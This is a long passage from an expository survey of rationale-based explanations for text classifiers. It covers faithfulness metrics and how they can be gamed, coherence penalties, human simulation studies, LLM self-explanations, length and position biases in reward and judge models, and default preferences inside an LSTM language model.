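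| Rationale from | Original classifier | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random choice | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The classifier's accuracy on complete reviews didn't change. With the wrapper, random words scored far higher than LIME's words did without it.

Hsia and colleagues conclude that the scores aren't fit to guide research. Their trick alters the model's behaviour on fragments, so it is most damaging to comparisons between models, especially when a developer has a reason to want a good score. Comparing two methods on one unaltered classifier is safer because both are scored on the same behaviour, but it still measures only how that classifier reacts to fragments.

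Training a separate evaluation model on incomplete texts doesn't solve the problem either. EVAL-X scores a rationale by whether an independent model, trained on randomly masked texts, can recover the label from it. The method that selects the rationale can exploit this with a code, for example by choosing a full stop for every positive text and a comma for every negative one. Hsia and colleagues showed that two simple coding schemes achieve the best possible scores, although the rationales they produce contain no evidence for the label.

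A method can fairly report the score it optimises as a description of its output, as Anchors does with precision. But showing that its rationales are more faithful than LIME's requires a test that was not used in the optimisation, such as a planted shortcut or a different way of removing words. Zhou and Shah would also test whether the explanations help people with a practical task.

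## Coherence: short, readable rationales and what people learn from them

Faithfulness scores don't depend on whether a person can make sense of the rationale. In the toy text "Good, not bad", the misleading pair "good, not" gets perfect scores. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) requires a rationale to consist of short, coherent pieces of text, so that people can read it, and to be sufficient for nearly the same prediction as the full text.

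### Penalties for length and for breaks

Lei and colleagues trained two networks together. The generator gives each word a probability of being selected and samples words accordingly. The encoder makes a prediction from the selected words alone. In the main experiment, the encoder predicted the ratings that reviewers had given beers for appearance, smell and palate, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Nobody tells the generator which words are right. Training instead lowers this cost:

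$$\bigl\lVert \mathrm{enc}(z, x) - y \bigr\rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

Here *x* is the text, *y* is the true rating, and $z_t$ is 1 if the generator selected word *t* and 0 otherwise. The squared error is small when the selected words are sufficient. The loss also rises by $\lambda_1$ for every selected word and by $\lambda_2$ for every switch between selected and unselected words. An unbroken passage in the middle of a text has two switches, however long it is.

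Lei and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ between 0.0002 and 0.0004, and $\lambda_2$ to twice that. With $\lambda_1$ at 0.0003, ten selected words add 0.003 to the loss. If they form one passage, the two switches add 0.0012. If they are ten isolated words, the 20 switches add 0.012. The difference of about 0.011 is larger than 0.0087, the mean squared error of a similar encoder that used the full text. Selecting scattered words therefore lowers the loss only if they predict the rating much better than a single passage.

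The penalty for breaks measures whether the selected words are adjacent, not whether they make sense together. In the toy text, "good, not" and "not, bad" get the same penalty because each is a pair of neighbours with one switch between selected and unselected words.

Each word is either selected or not, which gives no useful gradient, so Lei and colleagues sampled several selections for each review, computed the loss for each, and made those with lower loss more likely. Jain and colleagues later found that the results of this kind of training varied widely between runs, and that good results required an extensive hyperparameter search.

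Lei and colleagues tested the methods on about 1,000 reviews in which people had marked the aspects each sentence is about. The table gives the percentage of selected words that were in a sentence about the right aspect. The methods selected between 7% and 14% of the words.

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM on single words and pairs | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Attention weights | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
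| Generator, words selected independently | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| Generator, each choice depends on earlier ones | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

The generator finds the right part of a review. But the measure counts any word in a sentence about smell as correct, even "the", so it doesn't test whether the selected words read well. Lei and colleagues assumed that a short selection is interpretable and never asked people to rate the rationales.

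### One sentence, three outputs

Neither LIME nor Anchors penalises gaps between the words it selects. LIME represents a text as a row of zeros and ones showing which words are present but not which are next to each other. Anchors adds whichever word raises the precision most, wherever it is in the text. Contextual decomposition scores an unbroken phrase, so its output is always readable, but the user has to choose the phrase.

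Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, give an example from a film review that a neural network classified as positive: "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events."

- Anchors returned the single word "bittersweet".
- LIME returned five words, including "bittersweet", "rich" and "human", with weights smaller than 0.04 in size. The surrogate's intercept was 0.91, so it attributed almost none of the prediction to any word.
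- Contextual decomposition, which was not part of the study, would give one score for a phrase such as "rich with human events", if the user thought to ask about it.

The anchor is short, but a reader may wonder why "bittersweet" should make a review positive. LIME's list doesn't show whether "rich" and "human" belong together. The phrase from contextual decomposition reads best, but the method doesn't show that it mattered more than "simple in form".

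### Should a rationale be tidied up?

The case for coherence is that people understand words in context. "Rich" can describe a film or a producer, and a list of isolated words doesn't show which is meant. A list such as "form, human, rich" also makes a decision hard to dispute, because it contains no statement to argue against.

Requiring a rationale to be one unbroken passage can mislead readers, because the model may have relied on scattered words. In Seldon's tutorial on Anchors, one anchor for a negative label was "exercise, flashy", from the sentence "a visually flashy but narratively opaque and emotionally vapid exercise in style and mystification". The shortest unbroken passage with both words is "flashy but narratively opaque and emotionally vapid exercise". This is far easier to read, but most readers would conclude that "opaque" and "vapid" led to the label. The anchor shows that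 the classifier didn't need either word, and replacing it with the full passage would hide this oddity from a developer looking for faults.

Both arguments assume that the reader sees only the rationale. If the software colours "flashy" and "exercise" within the full sentence, the reader sees both the context and the words the method chose. This seems better when the reader has time for the full text, but it doesn't help someone who has to get through hundreds of long documents, which is when short rationales are most useful.

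When a confident prediction has many short anchors, we can also pick the most coherent one without losing precision. Requiring coherence from the start is riskier, because it excludes scattered words that might describe the model better.

### Readers look for a reason

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that people interpret highlighted words as if somebody had chosen them for a purpose. They cite a 1944 experiment in which participants attributed emotions and intentions to animated shapes. They also object to the word "rationale" because it suggests a human intent that the model may not have.

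According to Jacovi and Goldberg, a reader may take a highlighted passage as a summary or as evidence. A summary is chosen before the decision and contains all the information behind it, whereas evidence supports a decision already made from the full text. Confusing the two leads to mistakes. For example, a reader who takes the anchor "good" as a summary of "Good, not bad" will think that the other words played no part.

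LIME, Anchors and contextual decomposition all run after the model has made its prediction, so their outputs can only be evidence for that prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend a procedure that makes this explicit. The model predicts a label from the full text, a separate component selects some words, and a final check confirms that the model gives the same label for those words alone. Anchors comes close, but it checks the words within altered copies of the text instead of alone. LIME and contextual decomposition have no such check.

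Jacovi and Goldberg are more critical of models that select words first and predict from them, such as the one by Lei and colleagues. The generator, which selects the words, sees the whole text, so it could choose a label and pass it to the encoder through its selection, for example by picking words near the beginning for "positive" and near the end for "negative". The rationale would be faithful in the usual sense, because the encoder received nothing else, but the meaning of the words would be irrelevant to the prediction.

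To test whether the positions of the selected words can reveal a model's prediction, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to guess the prediction from the positions alone. On IMDB film reviews, where chance is 50%, it guessed 69.1% correctly for the design by Lei and colleagues and 54.2% for FRESH, the pipeline by Jain and colleagues. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this doesn't prove that the encoder uses the positions. The positions might only reflect where positive and negative reviewers tend to state their opinions. The penalty for breaks wouldn't stop an encoder from using positions, since an unbroken passage can also signal a label by its position.

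### Unbroken passages in the FRESH study

Jain and colleagues tested whether people prefer unbroken passages. For 100 film reviews and 100 reading-comprehension items from MultiRC, each method supplied rationales both as one passage and as separate words. Crowd workers saw only the rationale, and three judged each one. They chose a label, rated their confidence, and rated how easy the text was to read on a scale from 1 to 5.

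| Source of the rationale | Accuracy, one passage | Accuracy, separate words | Readability, one passage | Readability, separate words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, random | 84% | 65% | 3.80 | 2.07 |
| Film reviews, Lei and colleagues | 88% | 84% | 4.17 | 2.90 |
| Film reviews, FRESH | 92% | 87% | 3.88 | 3.63 |
| MultiRC, random | 65% | 58% | 3.49 | 2.39 |
| MultiRC, Lei and colleagues | 57% | 66% | 3.63 | 2.19 |
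| MultiRC, FRESH | 69% | 65% | 3.68 | 2.50 |

The workers found single passages easier to read in all six comparisons and labelled the text more accurately in five. With rationales marked by people, they reached 99% accuracy on film reviews and 87% on MultiRC.

A readability rating is a poor measure of a method. On film reviews, the random passages scored 3.80, almost the same as the 3.82 for human-marked rationales, so the workers were rating whether the words were consecutive, regardless of their relevance. People also labelled 84% of the random passages correctly, because the passages averaged more than 200 words and almost any 200 words of a film review reveal the reviewer's opinion.

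Restricting rationales to one passage had little effect on the FRESH classifiers' performance. With attention weights as the word scores, the F1 score on film reviews was 0.93 for passages and 0.94 for separate words. On news topics it was 0.88 for passages and 0.91 for separate words, and on medical abstracts it was 0.68 and 0.66. But these classifiers were trained on the rationales, so the figures don't show how much worse a passage would be than separate words at explaining an existing model.

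Jain and colleagues also acknowledge that their design doesn't explain why the pipeline selected particular words or how the classifier used them.

### Do explanations help people predict a model?

People may find a rationale easy to read and still learn nothing about the model from it. Hase and Bansal measured whether explanations help people predict a model's output, as Ribeiro and colleagues had done in their 2018 study of Anchors, but with stricter controls. Participants had to answer every question, so a method couldn't benefit from explanations that apply to only a few cases. The model was right on half of the examples, so guessing the true label didn't help.

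The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They worked with film-review sentences or with the income data that Ribeiro and colleagues had also used. Each participant took two tests:

- Forward test: participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations, and repeated the predictions.
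- Counterfactual test: participants saw an input, the model's prediction and an edited version of the input, and predicted the output for the edited version. They then repeated the task with an explanation of the original prediction.

Any improvement in the second round should therefore come from the explanations. Besides LIME and Anchors, Hase and Bansal tested a method that shows the edits needed to change the label, a model that compares each input with a similar training example (the prototype method), and a combination of all four. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, across both tests.

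| Method | Text | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Label-changing edits | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Combination | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Only LIME's gain on tables was statistically significant. On text, no method helped measurably. The confidence intervals there extend at least 9 points in either direction, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit, but the results don't support the large gains that Ribeiro and colleagues found with Anchors on tables and pictures.

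When Hase and Bansal grouped the same answers by type of test instead, the prototype method improved counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points, which was also significant. The two groupings contain 20 comparisons in total, and at the usual 5% threshold about one in 20 would look significant by chance, so the two positive findings are less secure than they appear.

The sentence about the "bittersweet" film shows why an explanation can fail. Replacing "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid" changed the model's prediction to negative. Only 7 of 13 participants predicted this after seeing an explanation. The anchor applies only to sentences with "bittersweet", so it gave no information about the edited one. LIME had listed all three changed words, but with weights too small to suggest that the label would change.

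Participants also rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. On text, LIME got the highest average, 4.78, and Anchors got 3.86, although neither had helped people much in predicting the model. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted the model better after explanations they had rated highly. For text, they estimate that raising a rating from 4 to 5 goes with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Ratings therefore can't replace testing what people learn from an explanation.

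Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, ran a similar test with a language model, GPT-5-mini, in place of people. GPT-5-mini was given a passage, a question and another model's answer, and had to predict the other model's answer to a second question about the same passage. They compared its accuracy with and without an explanation of the first answer on 1,204 pairs of questions. The table gives the gain in exact matches, in percentage points.

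| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Most important sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Sentence and word together | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Selected evidence, reworded by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| The model's own explanation after answering | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| The model's reasoning before answering | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

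MExGen, a perturbation method related to SHAP, selected the words and sentences. Whole sentences helped and single words did not, which fits the case for coherence. But a sentence also contains more information than a word, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of readability. Fluent wording alone added very little.

When Hong and Roth used Llama 3's reasoning to predict the other two models' answers, it still raised accuracy by 18.2 points on average, so most of the benefit came from help with the questions themselves rather than from information about Llama 3. GPT-5-mini, not people, made these predictions, and Hong and Roth leave open how closely they match what people would learn.

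### Language models that pick their own words

A language model can also produce a rationale itself, if someone asks it to list the words that support its answer. Brandl and Eberle (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, compared such lists with words marked by people and with attribution scores. They tested Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Mistral, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, on three tasks:

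- Sentiment of film-review sentences in English, Danish and Italian, where the models' F1 scores were between 0.84 and 1.00.
- Signs of forced labour in English news articles, with F1 scores between 0.25 and 0.79.
- Claims about climate change, each with five snippets from Wikipedia, with F1 scores between 0.24 and 0.45 for the verdict on the claim.

For sentiment and forced labour, Brandl and Eberle asked for a rationale only when the model had answered correctly, so those results don't cover how a model explains its mistakes.

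Cohen's kappa measures agreement with people, where 0 is chance level and 1 means identical selections. On film reviews, kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, but it was only 0.32 for Mistral in Danish, 0.31 for Mistral in Italian and 0.33 for Gemma 3 in Danish. Agreement depended strongly on text length and task difficulty. On the climate claims, the three human annotators had an average kappa of only 0.36 with one another, so even a perfect method couldn't agree closely with all of them.

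The attribution methods, which trace the output back through the network, often highlighted formatting and structural tokens instead of content words. In experiments with Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Mixtral, human rationales and the models' self-explanations were much more similar to each other than to the attribution scores. Yet the self-explanations, though closer to the human rationales, did about as well as the attribution scores on tests of faithfulness.

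Brandl and Eberle don't know why the self-explanations resemble human ones. Training on human feedback may encourage explanations that people like. The film reviews were probably in the models' training data, and Brandl and Eberle can't rule out that the human rationales were too. A model that lists words after answering is generating new text, and nothing in the procedure ensures that the list reflects the computation behind the answer.

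Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, call self-explanations highly plausible and questionably faithful, but argue that they can still be highly actionable, meaning that they help people decide what to do. They want evaluations to measure actionability too. Their argument is reasonable for someone who needs a second opinion on a document, but weaker for someone who needs to know why the model gave its answer, for example in a dispute over an automated decision.

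### What agreement with people proves

High agreement with people is evidence that an explanation is plausible, but not that it is faithful to the model. A method that ignored the model and highlighted emotional words would also agree well with people on film reviews. Low agreement may mean that the method chose the wrong words, or that it correctly found that the model relies on formatting or on words such as "said".

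Agreement is more informative for designs like Lei and colleagues', where the encoder receives only the selected words. When 96% of those words come from sentences about a beer's appearance, the encoder can hardly base its rating on comments about taste. The generator could still have used those comments, since it received the full review.

Agreement with human rationales is less trustworthy when a model has been trained to match them. Jacovi and Goldberg give an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose a model has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, and its selector has learned to imitate human rationales. The selector could choose "negative" because of "Iran" but highlight "disappointed", which people would find a more acceptable reason. The rationale would match a human annotator's exactly, yet changing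 "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the prediction.

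## What a word subset leaves out about a model's inherent preferences

The rationale for the "Iran" review was misleading, but an accurate one was possible because "Iran" was in the text. Some influences on a prediction do not correspond to any word. A classifier may lean toward one label before it has any evidence, or favour long texts whatever they contain. These are inherent preferences, which are tendencies across inputs rather than responses to particular words.

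An argument that rationales can't express inherent preferences runs as follows:

1. A rationale contains only words from the text.
2. Explanation methods score these words against a reference state in which they are missing.
3. An inherent preference belongs to that reference state or to the text as a whole.
4. A rationale therefore cannot contain an inherent preference.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise needs a qualification.

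A rationale by definition contains only words from the text, and LIME, Anchors and contextual decomposition all follow this rule when they explain text. Researchers chose this rule, and the mathematics doesn't require it. In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues used Anchors to explain a part-of-speech tagger, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. They let anchors refer to the tags of neighbouring words, which allowed the anchor "if the previous word is a determiner, 'play' is a noun". A researcher could likewise give LIME a feature for "more than 100 words", but the explanation would no longer be a subset of the words.

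LIME and contextual decomposition both measure a word's effect against a reference state. LIME compares texts with and without the word, and contextual decomposition measures the word's effect on a gate starting from the bias. Anchors never subtracts a reference. Suppose a model keeps its label on 94% of perturbed texts when no word is fixed, and on 96% when "film" is fixed. "Film" is then a valid anchor at the 0.95 threshold, although fixing it adds only two percentage points.

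The third premise is the most doubtful. A classifier that treats the word "Posting" as evidence of atheism does so in every text that contains the word. This is also a tendency across inputs, and a rationale can show it. The premise is more plausible for default labels and for preferences about length, position or format.

### A classifier with a default

Suppose a classifier returns "positive" unless the text contains "awful". It labels "The cast saves a thin plot" positive. It also labels all of LIME's shortened copies positive, so every word gets a weight of 0 and the intercept is 1. The fit is perfect, but it doesn't attribute the prediction to any word.

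With Anchors, the model labels every perturbation positive as long as the replacement words never include "awful". The empty rule and every one-word rule then have a precision of 1. The algorithm in the 2018 paper adds a word to the empty rule before it tests anything, so it would return one arbitrary word, such as "plot", and a reader would probably conclude that the plot mattered. An implementation that tests the empty rule first would return no words, which is a better answer but easy to mistake for a software failure.

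Contextual decomposition needs a network, but a single linear layer is enough to represent the rule. Its score is 1 − 2 × awful, where "awful" counts as 1 if the word is present and 0 otherwise, so the score is above zero exactly when the rule returns "positive". The table compares the explanations for this text with those for "An awful plot".

| | "The cast saves a thin plot" | "An awful plot" |
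|---|---|---|
| Prediction | positive | negative |
| LIME weights for "positive" | 0 for every word | −1 for "awful", 0 for the others |
| LIME intercept for "positive" | 1 | 1 |
| Anchor | any word, or none | awful |
| Contribution to the score | 0 from every word, 1 from the constant | −2 from "awful", 1 from the constant |

The model's default preference appears in LIME's intercept, the empty rule in Anchors and the linear network's constant. It is harder to separate in an LSTM because contextual decomposition assigns some of the bias products to the phrase. Some of the default can therefore appear as small positive scores for words such as "cast".

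The explanations are informative for one label and nearly blank for the other. An image classifier from Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) had a similar default. They deliberately trained it on 20 photos in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photos, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise. It therefore predicted "husky" because snow was absent, which LIME cannot highlight.

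Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course saw ten predictions. Without explanations, 12 students mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature, and 10 trusted the classifier. With LIME's explanations, 25 mentioned snow or the background, and 3 trusted the classifier. The students saw predictions of both labels, so they could work out the rule from the "wolf" explanations. Someone with a single "husky" explanation would have had much less evidence for that rule.

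### Preferences for length, position and format

A preference for length does show in LIME's weights. Suppose a model's score is 0.1 times the number of words. In a text without repeated words, LIME gives every word a weight of 0.1. Cutting the list to the top five words hides the fact that all the weights are equal. The choice of five would be arbitrary, and their weights would be the same if only those words raised the score, by 0.1 each.

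With Anchors, a model's preference for longer texts can look like evidence from words or like a default, depending on the replacement rule. Suppose a classifier returns "positive" for any text of at least four words, and the input has six different words. If the software deletes each unfixed word with probability 1/2, fixing three words gives a precision of 7/8 and fixing any four gives 1, so all 15 sets of four words are equally good anchors. If the software instead uses placeholders that count as words, the length never changes and the empty rule has a precision of 1.

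A model that compares two answers may prefer one because of its position. If a model always chose the first answer, LIME would give every word a weight of 0, because deleting words wouldn't change the choice. Swapping the answers would reveal the preference, but an explanation based only on which words are present can't show the effect of the swap, since the swapped text contains the same words.

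Some explanation methods can show a format preference that others can't. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures format preferences by counting characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that mark bold text. A method that scores tokens can highlight an exclamation mark, but LIME's software splits text at punctuation by default, so it has no feature for one.

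### Evidence from judges and reward models

Such preferences are common in two kinds of model that developers use to assess language model output. A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train a language model toward answers people prefer. A judge model is a language model that compares answers according to instructions.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judge models, found that judges favoured the answer shown first for every criterion and every language. The effect was strongest for relevance and weakest for naturalness. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B also chose longer answers considerably more often than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini chose them slightly less often. When human annotators called a comparison a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer in 68.7% of cases, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish.

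The ties are the most useful part of this evidence because the annotators saw no difference in quality between the answers, which makes a judge's preference for the longer one harder to justify. In other cases, a judge that prefers the longer answer may only be agreeing with people, who often prefer longer answers too.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models with controlled edits. For each school mathematics question, they produced a concise correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length and a verbose correct answer. The concise correct answers averaged 171 words and the verbose ones 477. A reward model without a length preference should rank the concise and verbose correct answers above the incorrect one equally often.

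None of the five models passed. An older model built on DeBERTa favoured verbose answers. Several newer models did the opposite and sometimes preferred a shorter wrong answer to a long correct one, apparently because their training data had been selected to remove the earlier preference for length. Fein and colleagues also found these preferences:

- Position: accuracy or choice rates varied by 2% to 28% across the positions of the answer options.
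- Confidence: accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty.
- Agreement with the user: when the user suggested a wrong answer, the models sided with the user in 24% to 63% of cases, even on questions they otherwise got right.
- Style: rewards correlated weakly with how typical an answer was of a particular language model's writing.

The preference for agreement depends on how the answer relates to the user's message. The same answer gets a higher reward after a message it agrees with than after one it disagrees with, so highlighting words in the answer alone cannot explain the difference.

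A reward model's preference for longer answers isn't always a fault. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that two ways of removing it lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer. It also notes that longer answers are over-represented among the answers people chose in the training data. A reward model can therefore learn to treat length as a sign of quality even when the data records human choices accurately.

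### Word scores or a contrast between two answers

To explain a reward model, *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses Shapley values to divide the reward for an answer among its tokens. In its toy example, "I like apples" has a reward of 2.1, and the token scores add up to about that. If each token received 0.7, the scores couldn't show whether the model favors those three words or would give 0.7 to any word.

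Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, applied LIME and SHAP to reward models they had trained on pairs of assistant replies, one of which people had preferred. They concluded that the models relied more on context, such as a safe and supportive framing, than on isolated keywords. They had to infer this because it can't be expressed as a list of words.

They also gave the models four extra inputs: the answer's length, a refusal indicator, a toxicity score and the answer's similarity to the prompt. With these, ROC-AUC rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. Because length was now an input, SHAP could score it separately. This helps someone building a model, but it doesn't explain an existing model that receives only text.

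Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, asked instead what would reverse a preference between two answers. Their method has four steps:

1. GPT-4o identifies the words in each answer that are relevant to one of 15 attributes, such as harmlessness, correctness or verbosity.
2. It rewrites the preferred answer to make it worse on that attribute, or the other answer to make it better.
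3. The reward model scores the rewritten answer against the original competitor.
4. If the preference reverses, the attribute counts as strongly relevant to the original choice.

The share of comparisons that reverse when an attribute changes measures the model's general sensitivity to that attribute. Jiang and colleagues could check this measure because only one of their three reward models had been trained on a dataset about harmless answers. That model was the most sensitive to harmlessness and related attributes on that dataset.

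They also found two models that made the same choice for different reasons. For a question about a phone number, both preferred the answer that withheld private information. One model's preference reversed when the rewriting changed the answer's appropriateness, relevance or assertiveness, among other attributes. The other's reversed only when the rewriting changed sensitivity or informativeness, which suggests it was responding to the privacy risk.

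The method can find only the preferences that its 15 attributes describe, which don't include an answer's position. Rewriting an answer to change its verbosity can also change how informative it is. Some comparisons don't reverse under any edit. On the dataset with the longest answers, the method reversed the preference from both sides in only 33% of cases.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, replaced the fixed list with a language model that reads two answers and describes in sentences what behaviour the reward model may have favoured. To test a description, they add that behaviour to the answer with the lower reward, which should raise its reward, and remove it from the answer with the higher reward, which should lower its reward. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed both tests, with the best of three versions of RewardExplainer for each reward model.

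| Reward model | Jiang's method | GPT-4o | RewardExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 21.1 | 35.6 | 48.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (1.7B) | 23.1 | 35.0 | 41.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2 | 38.1 | 45.3 |

RewardExplainer was trained on results from the same kind of test, so its lead partly reflects its training. Even so, more than half of its descriptions failed. A sentence can describe a preference that no single word shows, such as one for long answers, but fluent sentences about a reward model are often wrong.

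### Preferences for particular words do show

The argument from the three premises fails for preferences about words. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues trained an SVM to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in 20 newsgroups, a collection of old online discussions. The SVM was 94.0% accurate on test posts from the same collection. LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

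To measure how much this mattered, the researchers collected 819 web pages on each subject. The classifier was only 57.3% accurate on these pages, where guessing would give 50%. They then trained a second SVM after removing many of the words they expected not to generalise. It did worse on the newsgroup test posts, at 88.6%, but better on the new pages, at 69.0%, so a developer who relied on test accuracy alone would have chosen the classifier that generalised worse.

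One explanation raises the suspicion, but a claim about the classifier needs more of them. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore proposed submodular pick, a procedure that chooses a few explanations to represent the whole model. It starts with a table *W*, in which $W_{ij}$ is the absolute LIME weight of word *j* in text *i*. It then computes the general importance of each word and the coverage of a set *V* of explanations:

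$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}} \qquad c(V) = \sum_j \mathbf{1}\bigl[\exists\, i \in V : W_{ij} > 0\bigr]\, I_j$$

A word is important if it has large weights in many explanations. The coverage of a set of explanations is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of them. Finding the best set is impractical for large collections, so the procedure adds one explanation at a time, always the one that increases coverage most. The resulting set is guaranteed to have at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

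Here is an example with invented weights:

| Text | Posting | Host | God | Bible | Coverage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| C | 0.34 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.7 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| Importance | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | |

The procedure can start with A or B. If it picks A, B adds nothing, because A already contains both of B's words. It then picks C, which adds 0.5 for "God".

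The procedure's coverage score does not count the model's default prediction. For the "awful" classifier, every text without "awful" has a row of zeros, so one explanation of a negative prediction reaches full coverage, and the user would see only "awful". This summarizes the rule well if the user also knows that all other texts had zero weights.

### What crowd workers did with the explanations

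Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers with a basic knowledge of religion to choose between the two newsgroup classifiers. Each worker saw both classifiers' explanations of six posts side by side, with up to six words per explanation. One hundred workers used each combination of explanation method (LIME or greedy removal) and selection method (submodular pick or random choice). All four combinations helped workers identify the classifier that did better on the new pages. Submodular pick worked much better than random choice, and LIME worked better than greedy removal.

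In another experiment, workers repaired the worse classifier without knowing about the new web pages. Ten workers each saw ten explanations, with ten words per explanation, and marked the words that the classifier shouldn't use. The researchers retrained it once for each worker, without the words that worker had marked, which gave ten new classifiers. Five more workers then repaired each of these, and another five repaired each of the resulting 50, for a total of 250.

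Accuracy on the new pages improved, more so with submodular pick than with random selection. Each worker needed about 3.6 minutes, and repairing a classifier took less than 11 minutes. With submodular pick, the workers removed 200 words on average, 174 of which had been chosen by at least half the workers.

These results are strong evidence that local rationales can reveal a preference for particular words, and that people without training can act on it. The workers succeeded because they could tell that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism. If the classifier had preferred long posts, they would have had no suspicious word to remove.

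Several anchors together can describe more of a model than one, although even ten well-chosen anchors covered only about half of the rearrest data. An anchor can also hint at a model's default answer. The single word "What" was enough for one model to answer "dog", and because "What" is so uninformative, this pointed to a general tendency to give that answer.

### Reading defaults from inside a network

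A researcher with access to a network's weights can look for its default preferences directly. In 2019, Jumelet and colleagues did this by applying a generalised form of contextual decomposition to an LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units, trained on Wikipedia. They studied how the model chose between singular and plural verbs and between "he" and "she".

Jumelet and colleagues change which products of gates and content count as the phrase's own contribution. In "The boys near the car greet", the verb has to be plural because of "boys", but the words in between affect when the network uses that information. The 2018 rules put every product that mixes the phrase with other words in the outside part, which loses part of the effect of "boys". Jumelet and colleagues count a product as inside if its content comes from the phrase, even when other words control the gate. A product of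 outside content with a gate that the phrase controls stays outside.

They could then choose other sets of products to answer other questions. To isolate the default, they treated every word as outside and only the network's biases and starting state as inside. The words could still affect this part through the gates. They also computed the subject's contribution without any products that involve a bias.

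The table gives the percentage of sentences for which each part of the network's score favoured the correct verb. Every sentence has a second noun between the subject and the verb, like "car" in the example.

| Subject, second noun | Full model | Subject's contribution | Biases only | Subject without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, singular | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 72.7 |
| Singular, plural | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
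| Plural, singular | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Plural, plural | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 | 99.8 |

The biases favour the singular verb almost regardless of the sentence, so they are nearly always right for singular subjects and wrong for plural ones. Without the biases, the subject's contribution leans toward the plural. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the model defaults to the singular and predicts a plural verb only when the subject supplies evidence for one.

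We would expect this from the argument about rationales. Highlighting "boys" is a good explanation for a plural verb, but much of the reason for a singular verb is in the model's weights, so highlighting the subject would overstate its role.

The pronoun test used sentences such as "The father likes the woman, because he/she". One version had nouns with a definite gender, such as "king" and "bride", and the other had job titles with a stereotypical gender, such as "doctor" and "nurse". The table shows the percentage of cases in which each part of the score favoured "he" over "she".

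| Subject, object | Definite gender, full model | Definite gender, biases only | Job titles, full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male, male | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Male, female | 58.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
| Female, male | 37.0 | 100 | 88.8 |
| Female, female | 1.2 | 100 | 84.6 |

The model's default pronoun is masculine. Two definitely female nouns were enough to overcome this default, but two stereotypically female job titles usually weren't. Part of the default comes from the final layer, where the constant for "he" is 7.75 and the constant for "she" is 6.09. All else equal, that difference makes "he" about five times as likely as "she".

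A model's default need not be the more frequent option in its training data. The default pronoun, "he", was nearly four times as common as "she". The default verb form, however, was singular, even though the plural verbs in the agreement test were more than five times as common as the singular ones. The final layer's constants favoured plural verbs on average, but the biases in the gates favoured singular ones strongly enough to outweigh this.

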